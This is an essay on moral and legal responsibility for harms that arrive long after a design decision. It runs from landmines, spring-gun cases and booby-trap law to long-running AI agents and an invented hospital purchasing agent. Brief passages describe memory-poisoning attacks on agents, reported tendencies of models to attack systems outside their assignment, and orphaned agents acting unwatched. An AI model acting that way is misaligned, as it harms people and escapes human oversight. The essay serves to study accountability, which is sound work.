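# Responsibility for harms that arrive long after the design decision, from landmines to long-running AI agents

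## Delayed-action harms and long-running agents

A delayed-action harm is an injury that occurs long after the decision that made it possible, with no further act by the person who decided. The landmine is the standard example. A soldier buries one, and twenty years later, when the war is over and the soldier is perhaps dead, a farmer steps on it. Set traps, corroding machine parts and slow poisons such as asbestos raise the same difficulty, because by the time the injury happens, the people who made the choice are doing other things and circumstances have changed. Software can now raise it too. AI companies sell agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions on a computer in pursuit of a goal, and some agents can keep acting for months or years without a new instruction for each step. If one of them injures somebody in its third year, it is not obvious who is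 responsible, on what legal or moral basis, or for how long.

Mines show how large such harm can grow. Mines and other explosive remnants of war, such as unexploded shells and bombs, killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to the yearly count by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. The campaign also found that about 84% of the casualties were civilians, as ABC News reported in *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). MAG, a mine-clearing charity, puts the rise over 2024 at 10% in *2026 Landmine Monitor out now*. *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), a report in the Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad, gives at least 1,955 dead and 4,930 injured, which leaves 44 people in neither group.

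Some of these people were killed or injured by recently laid weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes the total partly to new use and production. In Myanmar, where the army and the militias fighting it both use mines widely, ABC News counted 1,891 casualties, more than in any other country. Syria, with 1,602, is a clearer example of delayed harm. Casualties there rose by more than half as civilians went home after the Assad government fell at the end of 2024, because more people were walking over weapons left behind by the fighting.

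### Three ways a harm can wait

Some devices cause harm only when triggered. A mine or a spring gun (a firearm rigged to a door or a wire) is complete and dangerous on the first day and, barring rust or a flat battery, equally dangerous nearly twenty years later. Time increases the chance of injury only because more people pass by. The victim usually sets off the device without realizing it.

In other cases a product is safe enough when it is sold, or seems so, but a defect develops over time. A seal perishes, a bolt weakens from fatigue, or an airbag's propellant degrades in a humid climate. The slow change can also happen inside a person, as when someone breathes in asbestos fibres at twenty-five and falls ill at sixty. Lawyers call this a latent injury, meaning bodily harm that appears only years after the exposure that caused it.

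An agent differs from a landmine because it keeps acting. When the developer releases the software, the order, message or payment that later hurts someone may not exist yet. There is only a rule or a permission, which the agent applies to facts that turn up later. Because it acts repeatedly, an agent has many more chances to cause harm than a mine does. People also have many more chances to notice a problem, since an agent that acts every week can leave a record every week, while a mine gives no sign until it explodes.

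Real agents can mix the three. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents that retain information between sessions, describes attacks in which somebody plants a false entry in an agent's memory and the entry takes effect much later, after the attacker has gone. Such an attack is much like a landmine. The survey also describes stored procedures that worked once and that the agent repeats after circumstances have changed, which looks more like a part wearing out.

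### What changes between design and injury

Four things can shift while the harm is still waiting, and most disputes about old decisions turn on at least one of them.

People can gain or lose relevant knowledge in the years after a design decision. A manufacturer may learn ten years later that a material causes cancer. An army may lose its minefield maps, or the only engineer who understood a system may retire.

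Harm can also depend on a system's surroundings, as it did for Syria's returning families. Software provides stranger cases. In the podcast *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), Zittrain, a legal scholar, retells the story of two Amazon booksellers who each appeared to have set an automatic pricing rule. One priced a used book at 1% below the rival copy. The other, who probably did not own the book and planned to buy it from the first if an order came in, priced it about 30% above. Each rule was sensible alone, but together they pushed the price of a book worth perhaps twenty dollars past two million. Neither seller was wrong about conditions at the time they wrote their rule, but each had assumed that nobody else was running one.

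Owners and staff change too. Land passes to new farmers, machines go to second and third buyers, companies merge or go bankrupt, and the employee who set up a system takes another job.

The last is the maker's ability to intervene, which is where agents differ most from mines. A soldier who has left the field can do nothing about a mine. A car manufacturer can write to owners and hope they bring the car in. A company that runs an agent on its own servers may be able to correct or stop it the same day, though it loses most of that power once customers run copies on their own machines. If a duty depends partly on what a person can do, the maker of a hosted agent has a weaker excuse than almost any other maker discussed so far.

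### The parts of a long-running agent

A long-running agent is an AI system that keeps taking actions towards a goal for weeks or years without a new instruction for each one. Companies already offer the means to build them. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide from the developer of the Claude models, describes agents that "run indefinitely" and decide how and when to act across many sessions. The name "always-on" is slightly misleading, because Ding and colleagues define the category by what the system retains, not by whether it runs constantly. Their definition includes a program that wakes once a day and acts on stored records, but excludes one that runs around the clock and wipes its records after every request.

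The model is only one component. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, point out that a language model by itself has no continuing loop of action and so is not yet an agent. It needs surrounding software, which engineers call the harness. They divide the harness into eight parts:

- planning, including when to stop;
- context and memory;
- the tools through which the model acts;
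- standing instructions;
- the sandbox, a technical boundary on what the program can reach;
- permissions, which settle what it may do without asking;
- checks and logs;
- the runtime, which handles retries, timeouts and resumption.

Sandboxes and permissions can fail independently. For example, a program can stay inside its sandbox and still delete files there that nobody authorised it to touch.

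The harness matters to responsibility because it changes what the same model does. On one set of 50 programming tasks that Gertler and colleagues cite, a single model scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. The harness also affects safety. OpenAI reported that its models' measured tendency to attack computer systems outside their assignment can fall more than 100-fold under a production harness and instructions, compared with its research set-up. This result comes from one evaluation by one company, but it is enough to show that blaming only the model for an accident leaves out whoever chose the harness.

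A capable program becomes a long-running agent when it also has a schedule and credentials. The schedule starts the agent without a person present, and the credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) give it access to other systems. Both are now ordinary product features. Anthropic added scheduled runs and a credential store to its hosted agents in June 2026, as Tech Times reported in *Claude Managed Agents Add Cron Schedules and Credential Vaults* (2026).

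Over the years an owner will probably replace the model, perhaps several times. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, propose a design that makes explicit what stays behind. They treat the agent as the combination of its identity, its memory and its "body", meaning its code, prompts, tools and policies. The model, the harness and the host computer are replaceable equipment. (They draw the harness more narrowly than Gertler and colleagues, who count tools and memory as part of it.)

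| Part | What it does | After a change of model, in Zhao and Zhao's design |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Chooses the next action | Replaced |
| Harness, in the narrow sense | Runs the model and carries out its tool calls | Can stay or change |
| Memory | Holds past facts, preferences and unfinished work | Stays |
| Schedule | Starts the agent at set times | Stays |
| Credentials | Open accounts and other systems | Stay |
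| Tools, code and prompts | Define what the agent can do and how | Stay |

Zhao and Zhao tested this on a working system. They moved an agent to another computer and from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude, and it kept its identity, memory, code version and task numbers. The tests were few and partly supervised, and the researchers do not claim that the agent behaves the same way afterwards. That reservation matters most for responsibility, because a new model can take over the old schedule, passwords and notes and make different choices with them, although nobody has reconsidered whether it should have that access.

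Lasting memory and lasting authority deserve separate treatment. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes this distinction and identifies authority as the greater concern, because a scheduled agent that can repeatedly alter live systems may encounter changed policies, outdated assumptions or people nobody had in mind at the start. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified, only 72 dealt with what entitles a stored item to influence an action, and only 27 offered any means of rollback. They warn that an access token can remain valid after the consent that justified it has ended. There is little public evidence on how agents manage obligations over months or years, so claims about their long-run behaviour rest more on reasoning from their memory and authority than on observation.

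### Developer, deployer and host

An agent has a developer, a deployer and a host. The developer builds the model or the agent software. The deployer is the person or organisation that uses the agent for its own purposes. The host runs the agent or its model on its computers. One company can fill two of these roles, as when a developer runs the agent on its own servers. Several companies can also share a role. For example, the firm that trains a model is often not the firm that builds a purchasing agent on top of it. Release is the moment the developer makes the agent available for others to use.

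Calling an AI system an "agent" does not settle who is responsible for the harm it causes. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on someone else's behalf and under that person's control, with the power to affect that person's legal position. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) argues that AI agents are fundamentally software and that applying the law of human agents to them directly is a poor way to manage them, though that law is useful as a list of things that can go wrong.

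### Four legal terms

Negligence is injuring someone by failing to take the care that a reasonable person in the same position would have taken. Courts are supposed to judge the defendant by what people knew or should have known at the time, which is hard to do fairly once everyone has seen the result.

Under strict liability, a person or company must pay for an injury even if they took every reasonable precaution, but the victim must still prove that their activity or product caused it. Common examples are blasting with explosives and, in many countries, selling a defective product.

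American courts recognize three kinds of product defect: an item's departure from its own design, a design that makes every item needlessly dangerous, and a missing or inadequate warning. A claim about design often depends on whether the maker could have chosen a safer alternative, so it involves much of the same argument as a claim that the maker failed to take reasonable care. Under European Union law, a product is defective if it does not offer the safety that people are entitled to expect.

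A treaty binds the states that join it. It applies to soldiers and manufacturers mainly through national law, so an injured person can seldom sue under it directly. States can also withdraw, as five European members of the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty recently did.

### Zittrain's warning about forgotten agents

Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, warned in 2024 about agents that users set up and then forget. In the Lawfare podcast, Zittrain names three qualities that make software more of an agent: it works out its own steps towards a general goal, it acts on the outside world, and it carries on without further effort from anybody. The third quality matters for delayed harms. Most services need someone to keep them going, for example by paying a subscription, and each payment gives that person a chance to reconsider and leaves a record that can be traced to them. An agent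 with ten years of computing paid in advance can run without these regular payments. In Zittrain's words, "whoever got it started might be long gone", and the program would carry on as before.

In one of the podcast's examples, a person spends $500 on an agent that harasses an enemy wherever the enemy appears online, then forgets the grudge while the agent continues. Zittrain also compares such agents to space junk, which nobody owns and which produces more junk. He compares machine-learning models built into other products to asbestos, because both are useful, hidden, and hard to find once problems appear, since nobody keeps an inventory.

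Desai and Riedl think fears of this kind overlook how software works. An agent has to act through interfaces that other companies control, and a shop's system can refuse an order for a thousand pizzas. This is a good answer to the wild cases, but a weaker one when the request looks normal and comes from a customer with a valid account, for a product they buy every month. A monthly bill also does not guarantee the checkpoint that Zittrain values, because the accounts department may pay it automatically.

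### An invented example: the hospital purchasing agent

In this invented case, a developer releases a purchasing agent for hospitals in January 2027. When a usual item is out of stock, the agent may substitute "equivalent" supplies without anyone's approval. A hospital installs it that March, gives it a login to its suppliers' ordering systems and a weekly schedule, and asks an administrator to watch its orders. A cloud company hosts the agent. Over the first months, the agent builds a list of acceptable substitutes in its memory, identified by the suppliers' product codes.

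The administrator leaves in January 2028 and nobody takes over. The agent is now an orphaned agent, one that still runs although nobody responsible for it is watching it. It orders correctly for another sixteen months. In May 2029 a supplier reuses some old product codes, and the code for a synthetic glove becomes the code for a latex one. In June the usual gloves run out, the agent orders the substitute on its list, and a patient with a latex allergy has a severe reaction.

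| Date | Event | Months since release |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | The developer releases the agent | 0 |
| March 2027 | The hospital installs it | 2 |
| January 2028 | The administrator leaves | 12 |
| May 2029 | The supplier reuses product codes | 28 |
| June 2029 | Latex gloves injure the patient | 29 |

Each party has a defence. The developer can argue that hospitals wanted substitution and that the list was accurate when the agent made it. The hospital can argue that it bought a product advertised as needing no approval, and the supplier that it never promised to keep a code for ever. Installing a better model in 2028 might not have helped, because the login, the schedule and the glove list could all have stayed in place. Responsibility depends heavily on two facts missing from the story: whether the developer could still reach this agent in 2029, and whether it had heard by then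 of similar mix-ups at other hospitals.

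## Whether the passage of time lessens moral responsibility

In the hospital example, 29 months passed between the release and the injury. Philosophers who have asked whether delay reduces blame have mostly considered much longer delays.

### Parfit's glass and Feinberg's bomb

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagines leaving broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood. A hundred years later, the glass wounds a child. Parfit holds that whoever left the glass harmed the child, who would have walked through the wood unhurt if that person had buried it safely. In his view, it makes no difference that the child did not exist when the person left the glass.

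Wasserman (2005) recounts a case from the American philosopher Joel Feinberg in *Prenatal Harm and Preemptive Abortion in a Two-Tiered Morality*. Somebody hides a bomb in the closet of a new elementary school and sets its timer for thirty years. None of the pupils it injures was alive when the bomber set the timer, yet they clearly have a serious grievance.

Feinberg (1984) explains in *Harm to Others* how an act can harm someone who does not exist yet. To harm people is to set back their interests, the things in which they have a stake. A future child has no interests today, but we can predict some it will have, such as being able to walk. An act can therefore come years before the harm, which begins only when there is a person with an interest to damage. Steinbock and McClamrock (1994) accept this in *When is Birth Unfair to the Child?* even for negligence before the child's conception,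 though they note that courts have been very reluctant to do so.

### Why remoteness alone does not count

Parfit's main argument compares time with distance. Suppose someone shoots an arrow into a faraway wood and wounds a stranger. If the archer should have known that somebody might be there, the archer is guilty of gross negligence. The victim's distance is no excuse, nor is the archer's inability to identify the victim in advance. Parfit thinks the same holds for time: "Remoteness in time has, in itself, no more significance than remoteness in space."

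Someone could argue that time lessens responsibility because moral duties hold only between people who can help or hurt each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* points out that people alive now can harm remote future people, who cannot affect their lives in return. Parfit rejects this limit on morality. It would be odd if leaving broken glass mattered less because the child it later injures cannot harm the person who left it.

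Discounting, a practice from economics, is another way time might lessen responsibility. Cost-benefit studies often reduce the weight of future effects by a fixed percentage a year, so that at a rate *r* a harm *t* years away counts for 1/(1 + *r*)^*t* of the same harm today. At 5%, an injury twenty years from now counts for about 38% of an injury today. Parfit objects that over longer periods, one death next year would outweigh a billion deaths in 500 years. He adds that nobody proposes caring less about people by a fixed percentage for each yard of distance.

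He does accept that preparing to compensate later injuries takes less money now. A company that expects to pay a victim $1 million in twenty years needs to set aside only about $377,000 today if the money earns 5% a year. This doesn't make the later injuries less important, and the argument fails if the company will never pay, perhaps because nobody will be able to identify the victims. A developer that sets nothing aside therefore cannot use it to justify discounting distant injuries in its plans.

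If Parfit is right, a long delay is not in itself an excuse, but some of the things that tend to come with it can be.

### The harm seemed unlikely

Parfit accepts that people should give less weight to a harm that is less likely to happen. For example, a government deciding about nuclear waste might reasonably expect doctors to have a cure for radiation sickness in 400 years. If the risk really was small when someone made the decision, and removing it would have cost a great deal, that person may not be to blame even if the harm occurs.

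However, a harm that is unlikely in any one year can become much more likely over many years. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone steps on a particular buried mine. Over fifty years, the chance of an injury is about 40%. The number of copies matters in the same way. If each AI agent has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of causing an injury each year, a developer running ten thousand agents should expect roughly one injury every year. So designers can't excuse a harm as unlikely if they considered only the first year or only one copy.

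### Nobody could have known

Wasserman compares two pregnant women whose fetuses suffer equally severe injuries. One ate a food that nobody suspected was harmful. Only the other was reckless, because she kept playing contact sports although she knew the danger.

Ignorance is a weaker excuse when it concerns only the details. The archer did not know who was in the wood. The designer of the hospital's purchasing agent could not have known that a supplier would reuse a glove's product code in May 2029, but could have known that suppliers sometimes reuse codes. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that either the AI or the world around it may change later. Anyone who builds a long-running agent knows this from the start, which is reason enough to include a way of checking old assumptions.

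Ignorance also fails as an excuse when it results from not looking, as when a company never reads its complaints. Even a valid excuse ends once the person learns of the danger. If a manufacturer has sent out a thousand shipments of a poisonous material and then receives a convincing medical report, it may be blameless for those shipments but fully to blame for the next one.

### Other people made choices in between

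The child in Parfit's wood chose to go for a walk, but that does little to excuse the person who left the glass, because people commonly walk in woods. A later choice shifts blame away from the original designer when the person making it acts freely, understands the danger, and does something the designer had no particular reason to expect. If the person who left the glass had instead buried it deep in a sealed box, and a vandal had dug it up and scattered it over a playground, most of us would blame the vandal.

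Someone else's later choice does not excuse the designer when the design depends on that choice or invites it. A mine is designed to go off when someone steps on it, so its designer cannot blame the victim for stepping there. Similarly, a developer that advertises an agent as needing no approval has little basis for blaming a customer who let it act without approval.

A customer's careless use can still matter. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that evidence of a negligent policy for operating an agent might shift the balance of blame. It also observes that people tend to blame someone earlier in the chain because they are uncomfortable about their own part. Moral blame need not add up to a fixed total, unlike the damages a court has to divide. If two farmhands each leave a gate open and a bull escapes through both, each can be fully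 to blame.

### The person or the company has changed

Parfit thinks that time can make a difference. He imagines a ninety-year-old Nobel Peace Prize winner who confesses that, at twenty, he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl, and suggests that this man may no longer deserve punishment.

Parfit's reason comes from his theory of what makes someone the same person over time. He thinks this consists only of physical and psychological continuity, and that the psychological connections, such as memory and character, can be stronger or weaker. He compares the old man to an accomplice of the young one. Accomplices deserve more or less punishment depending on how involved they were, and the old man deserves less because so little connects him to the brawler. Parfit thinks this partly explains why many countries set a time limit for punishing all but very serious crimes. He agrees that the crime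 was still the old man's, but replies that complicity comes in degrees even though every accomplice is equally an accomplice.

Even if this is right, it applies only to punishment. If the policeman still limps, the old man's admirable character does not excuse him from paying for the treatment.

Companies can change more completely than people, since every employee may be new twenty years after a release. Parfit notes that most of us already think a nation consists of nothing more than its citizens living and acting together, and the same seems true of a company and its employees. It would be unfair to despise a new engineer for a choice somebody else made. But the company still holds the patents, customers and money that the choice brought in, and if it could disown the injuries, it would keep these benefits without answering for the harm. It could also reorganise itself to escape liability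 whenever a claim seemed likely. Parfit foresees similar abuse by individuals, such as someone who insincerely says that "only my past self" robbed the bank this morning. Moving to another firm does not change a careless designer's character.

### The victim would not otherwise have existed

The strangest of the possible excuses depends on how people come to exist. If your parents had conceived a child a month earlier or later, Parfit argues, it would have been a different child. Large decisions affect who meets whom and when they have children, so they gradually change who is alive. (Parfit asks how many of us could truly claim that we would exist if nobody had invented railways or motor cars.)

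In a case that Parfit calls Depletion, a community uses up its natural resources, so people live slightly better for three centuries and then much worse for many centuries. If the community had conserved its resources, different people would have been born, and the people who live badly would never have existed. So if their lives are still worth living, the decision was not worse for them. It was apparently worse for nobody, yet it seems wrong. The non-identity problem is the problem of explaining why.

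Parfit's partial answer is that an outcome is bad if the people who live are worse off than the people who would have lived instead, at least when the same number of people would live either way. Feinberg discusses a woman who ignores a warning and conceives during a temporary illness, so that her child is born with a withered arm but is glad to be alive. He concludes that she acted wrongly by "wantonly introducing a certain evil into the world", but did not wrong her child. Steinbock and McClamrock object that this leaves out the victim. They argue that parents have a special responsibility for the children they bring into the world, and can treat a child unfairly by creating it in very bad conditions. Both sides agree that such parents act wrongly, but disagree about whether the parents wrong the child.

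Most delayed-action harms do not raise this problem. In another essay, Wasserman distinguishes harming future people, for instance through floods or nuclear catastrophes, from creating people whose lives will be harder than those of others who might have lived. Parfit's glass is a case of harming a future person, since the same child would have come to the wood whether or not the glass was there. Even picking up the glass might, through a long chain of events, change who is born, but Parfit answers that nobody can predict such effects, so we may ignore them. The problem also does not arise when an AI agent injures an adult two years after its release, because that adult was alive before the release.

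The excuse that the victims would not otherwise have existed is strongest for very large projects. Suppose a country adopts a cheap energy policy and buries radioactive waste where earthquakes will become likely in the distant future. Three centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation and kills thousands of people, none of whom would have existed under a different policy. It is at least hard to say how the original choice was worse for them. But if an engineer could repair the waste store after those people are born and before the earthquake, and does nothing, the engineer harms them in the ordinary way, because the repair would save those same people.

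### Two equally careless designers

Suppose two designers at different companies each release a purchasing agent in 2027. Both know the agent should check that product codes still refer to the same goods, but each leaves the check out to meet a deadline. A supplier to the first designer's agent reuses a code, and a patient nearly dies, while the second agent's suppliers never reuse one. Most people would blame the first designer more, though both did the same thing with the same knowledge.

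Philosophers call it moral luck when people are judged by results they cannot control. Bernard Williams introduced the term in the 1970s, and Thomas Nagel developed the problem in a companion essay. Nagel points out that such judgments conflict with our apparent belief that people are responsible only for what they can control. One of his examples is a truck driver who has neglected his brakes and is to blame for much more if a child happens to run into the road.

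The principle about control is the main argument for judging the two designers alike, and long delays strengthen it. If blame depends on results, nobody can say in 2027 how badly either designer behaved, and the verdict might change in 2060, when both are dead. It is hard to believe that a supplier's renumbering could make a dead person's conduct worse. Blaming only the unlucky also sets a poor example, because most careless designs hurt nobody for years, and other designers will notice that the people responsible escaped blame.

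One objection to the principle that people are responsible only for what they control is that it may leave nothing to blame. Nagel observed that our circumstances and characters are also largely matters of luck. The designer did not choose to have an anxious temperament or an impatient boss. Williams used the term "agent-regret" for what a truck driver feels, and a bystander does not, after running over a child through no fault of his own. We would think less of a driver who felt nothing. The two designers also differ in what they owe, since the patient has a claim against only one of them.

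Wasserman considers a woman who risks injuring her future child by playing contact sports. He suggests that she is guilty of a reckless attempt to injure the child, and remains guilty even if a new kind of surgery repairs the damage before birth. But he notes that people generally think it less wrong to nearly maim someone than to actually maim them.

Perhaps we react differently to the two designers partly because an accident reveals the missing check at one company, while the same omission at the other stays hidden. The most defensible position seems to be that both designers deserve equal blame for their carelessness, but only one owes compensation, because only one has an injured person to compensate. Insurance can spread even that cost, because both companies pay premiums for the risk. The second designer's agent is still running without the check, so it may yet injure someone.

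### The responsibility gap

In the cases so far, the designer wrote the faulty rule, but when a machine learns, nobody may have written it. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we hold manufacturers responsible for defects because they can foresee and control how a product behaves. A machine that learns in use can act in ways its maker could not have predicted, so he concluded that it would be unfair to blame the maker. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) summarises the argument, society must either ban such machines or accept a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is responsible for what they do.

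Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose a robot deliberately kills soldiers who are surrendering. Its programmers may have warned that it could make choices they had not intended, the officer who sent it did not pick the targets, and it makes no sense to punish a robot. Sparrow thought a just war requires somebody to answer for each such death, and concluded that using these weapons would be wrong.

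Later writers disagree about how serious the responsibility gap is. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) distinguishes fatalists, who think nobody can close it, from deflationists, who think existing institutions can cope with the remaining uncertainty. Others, including Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, break it into several smaller problems.

The most direct reply is that releasing something unpredictable is itself a choice. We blame a person who lets a tiger loose in a town precisely because they cannot predict whom it will bite. Matthias is right that a developer may be unable to predict each action of a learning system, but developers can often know what kinds of action are possible and limit them. A company that cannot predict its agent's next order can still know that the agent places orders, and can stop it from spending more than $500.

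*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) goes further and calls the gap a mirage. It argues that current AI systems cannot bear any responsibility, so all of it stays with people: designers answer for the architecture, deployers for the setting in which they use it, and operators for checking the results. But it does not follow that a person is to blame whenever the machine is not, just as nobody is to blame for a lightning strike. When a developer has tested an agent thoroughly and restricted what it can reach, and it still causes an injury of a kind that no one had imagined, perhaps nobody acted badly. The victim may still deserve compensation, which a legal system can provide without finding anyone at fault.

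The reply also only partly answers Sparrow's worry. Under it, the developer is responsible for taking a risk, which is less than being responsible for a particular death. Anyone who would judge the two careless designers alike can accept that, but those who think results affect responsibility will find the reply incomplete.

Matthias and Sparrow both have in mind a person who loses control of the machine once it is in use. But the developer of a hosted agent may be able to monitor and correct it for years. If the logs have shown the same odd behaviour every week since 2027, the developer cannot call that behaviour unpredictable in 2029.

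### The duty of someone who can still prevent the harm

Blame for a decision depends on what someone knew and could do when they made it, while a duty to prevent harm depends on what someone knows and can do now. Suppose a caretaker finds the bomb in Feinberg's school in the twenty-ninth year. The caretaker had nothing to do with planting it, but obviously must clear the building and call the police. It would be terrible to close the closet door and go home.

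The person who created the danger can be equally innocent. Suppose a walker buries some broken glass as deeply as any sensible person would. Twelve years later a flood washes the soil away, and the walker passes by again and sees the glass. The walker was not wrong to bury it but would be wrong to leave it there now, and that wrong would date from the day of the second walk.

A stranger who sees the glass should also pick it up if that takes only a minute. If it takes a day of digging, it seems fairer to expect the work from the walker, who put the glass there and avoided carrying it home. The objection that a person who has done nothing wrong owes no more than anybody else has some force when the person gained nothing from the act, but much less when a company sold the product for profit and understands better than anyone how to repair it. The law also often places a special duty on whoever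 created a danger, even innocently.

Preventing the harm does not erase earlier blame. If the bomber comes back in the twenty-ninth year and removes the bomb, the children are safe, but the bomber is still to blame for having planned to kill them. Someone can also be to blame but have little power left to help, like a soldier who laid mines without mapping them. Even then, they can usually do something. The soldier can tell a clearance team which valley the mines are in, and a bomber in another country can telephone the school.

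Most excuses that weaken blame for an old decision do little to weaken a present duty. A company with entirely new staff still controls the update system, and the victims already exist. The company can no longer claim ignorance once the first reliable report arrives, and a danger that once seemed remote may by then be close to certain. The developer's ability to act and the losses from acting do limit the duty. A developer that cannot reach copies on its customers' machines may be able only to warn them, and a developer may be right to hesitate before stopping thousands of useful agents because of a small risk from one.

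The hospital case can involve this duty whatever we think of the original design. Suppose the developer heard in early 2029 that reused product codes had caused mix-ups at other hospitals, and could have added a check in an afternoon. If it did nothing, that was a new decision, made a few months before the patient was hurt.

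## Traps, later victims and the legal link to the original act

If the patient in the hospital example sues the developer, the patient's lawyer must connect an injury in June 2029 to choices people made before January 2027. English judges faced a simpler version of this problem two centuries ago, when landowners guarded their woods and gardens with spring guns and were usually absent when one fired.

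### The spring-gun cases

In Ilott v Wilkes (1820), a man went into a private wood to gather nuts, although he had been told that the owner kept spring guns there. He stepped on a hidden wire and a gun shot him. The Court of King's Bench decided for the owner. All the judges relied on the warning, according to *United States v. Gilliam*, a later decision of the Criminal Court of the District of Columbia.

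The Supreme Court of Connecticut's *Johnson v. Patterson*, an 1840 case about a man who scattered poisoned meal to kill his neighbour's fowls, sets out the reasoning of the English judges in *Ilott* in detail. They accepted that an owner standing in the wood could not lawfully have shot a man for picking nuts, but thought an absent owner needed harsher measures. Justice Holroyd added that a trespasser who ignored a warning had in effect fired the gun himself. If the owner had been there, seen the man coming and failed to do everything possible to stop him, Holroyd said, the injury might have counted as the owner's own act. So the owner's absence did help him in *Ilott*, once he had given a warning.

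Judge Sherman, writing for the Connecticut court, which ruled for the neighbour, thought this made no sense. An owner who would be liable if he stood and watched would be innocent if he set the same gun for the same purpose and went home. The trespasser meant only to trespass and hoped not to be shot, but the owner meant the gun to go off. Sherman also objected that a trap punishes "the malignant poacher and the poor insane wanderer" alike.

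Even Holroyd's reasoning offers little defence to the developer of a hosted agent. Holroyd excused the owner because he could not prevent the injury once he had left. A company that receives an agent's logs every week and can stop the agent the same day is more like an owner who stayed beside the trap and could still prevent the injury.

The English courts soon heard a case in which the landholder gave no warning, *Bird v Holbrook* (1828). A man grew expensive tulips in a walled garden nearly a mile from his house. After thieves took flowers and roots worth more than £20, he set a spring gun with wires across the paths. The gun shot a young man who had climbed in to fetch a stray peafowl, and the court found for the young man. Justice Burrough said that the grower would have had no right even to detain him in person, and that a man may not do indirectly what the law forbids him to do directly.

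By then Parliament had gone further, banning spring guns in May 1827 except inside a home between sunset and sunrise. It did so partly because landowners and their staff sometimes walked into their own traps, according to North Herts Museum's *Man Traps and Spring Guns at Burymead*. The Irish Statute Book's *Offences Against The Person Act, 1861* also punishes anyone who knowingly lets such a gun remain in place. A new owner who finds one in the barn can therefore be punished for leaving it there, even if the previous owner set it.

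The best-known American case is the Supreme Court of Iowa's *Katko v. Briney* (1971). Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse that intruders had broken into repeatedly for ten years. On 11 June 1967 they tied a shotgun to a bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom door. Edward, who said he was "mad and tired of being tormented", first aimed the gun at stomach height, then lowered it to the legs at Bertha's suggestion. Five weeks later Marvin Katko, who had come to steal old bottles and fruit jars, opened the door, and the shot destroyed part of his shinbone. A jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages, and the court upheld the verdict.

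The Iowa judges relied on the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute. Under it, landowners cannot use a mechanical device to do what they could not lawfully do in person. A warning does not make the trap lawful, so the argument that won Ilott would have failed in Iowa. Justice Larson dissented. The Brineys said they had only wanted to frighten intruders, and he thought the jury should have decided whether they meant to hit anyone. Iowa later made setting such a trap a crime in itself, under the Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017).

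The setter's absence failed as a defence in Bird and Katko because the judges asked what the setter could lawfully have done if present. The same question can occasionally help the setter. In Gilliam, a spring gun killed a thief in a goose house near the defendant's home. The judge told the jury that breaking in there at night to steal was burglary, which an owner could resist with deadly force, and the jury acquitted.

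### Booby-traps and the exploding pagers

Soldiers may set some traps that landowners may not. The main treaty on booby-traps, Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, came into force in December 1998. It regulates them without banning them altogether, according to *CCW Amended Protocol II*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

The treaty text, the United Nations' *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), defines a booby-trap as a device "designed, constructed, or adapted to kill or injure" that works unexpectedly when someone disturbs or approaches an apparently harmless object, or does something that seems safe. A separate category, "other devices", covers munitions that someone places by hand and that go off manually, by remote control or after a set time. For both, the protocol includes these rules:

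- Nobody may attach them to toys, food, medical supplies, graves, religious objects, or the wounded or dead, among other things.
- Nobody may use ones that take the form of harmless-looking portable objects "specifically designed and constructed to contain explosive material" (Article 7(2)).
- In towns away from ground combat, they must be on or close to a military target, or the people using them must protect civilians, for example with fences, sentries or warnings.
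- Whoever uses them stays responsible for them. When the fighting ends, whoever controls the land must clear it, and a force that has left must offer help.

Verdict's *Israel's Pager and Walkie-Talkie Strikes* (2024) also draws attention to the protocol's ban on devices that cause unnecessary suffering. (Separate rules limit how long some mines may stay active.)

On 17 September 2024, hundreds of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese political party and armed group, exploded across Lebanon and caused thousands of casualties (Giacomo, *Israel's Use of Exploding Pagers May Violate International Law*, 2024). Somebody had hidden explosives inside them. The legal scholar Lucas Roorda notes in *Is it Cake?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) that the victims included people standing near the pagers' users, and that at least one child died. Most observers attributed the attack to Israel.

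A pager that explodes on a remote signal fits the category of "other devices". If it explodes only after the user presses a button to read a message, it might also be a booby-trap. Article 7(2) covers both, so the harder question is whether these pagers were "specifically designed and constructed" to hold explosives. Brian Finucane of the International Crisis Group, whom Giacomo quotes, saw "a strong basis to conclude" that Israel had violated this rule, which would mean that a pager with a built-in bomb meets that description.

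On a narrower reading, the rule covers bombs made to look like ordinary objects, but not real, working pagers that someone later altered. The treaty's wording somewhat supports this reading, because its definition of a booby-trap mentions objects that someone has "adapted" and Article 7(2) does not. The argument is much weaker if the pagers were manufactured with explosives inside. Sari (2024), another international lawyer, replied to Roorda's post in *On Law, Cake and Booby-Traps*, and the scope of the rule remains in dispute.

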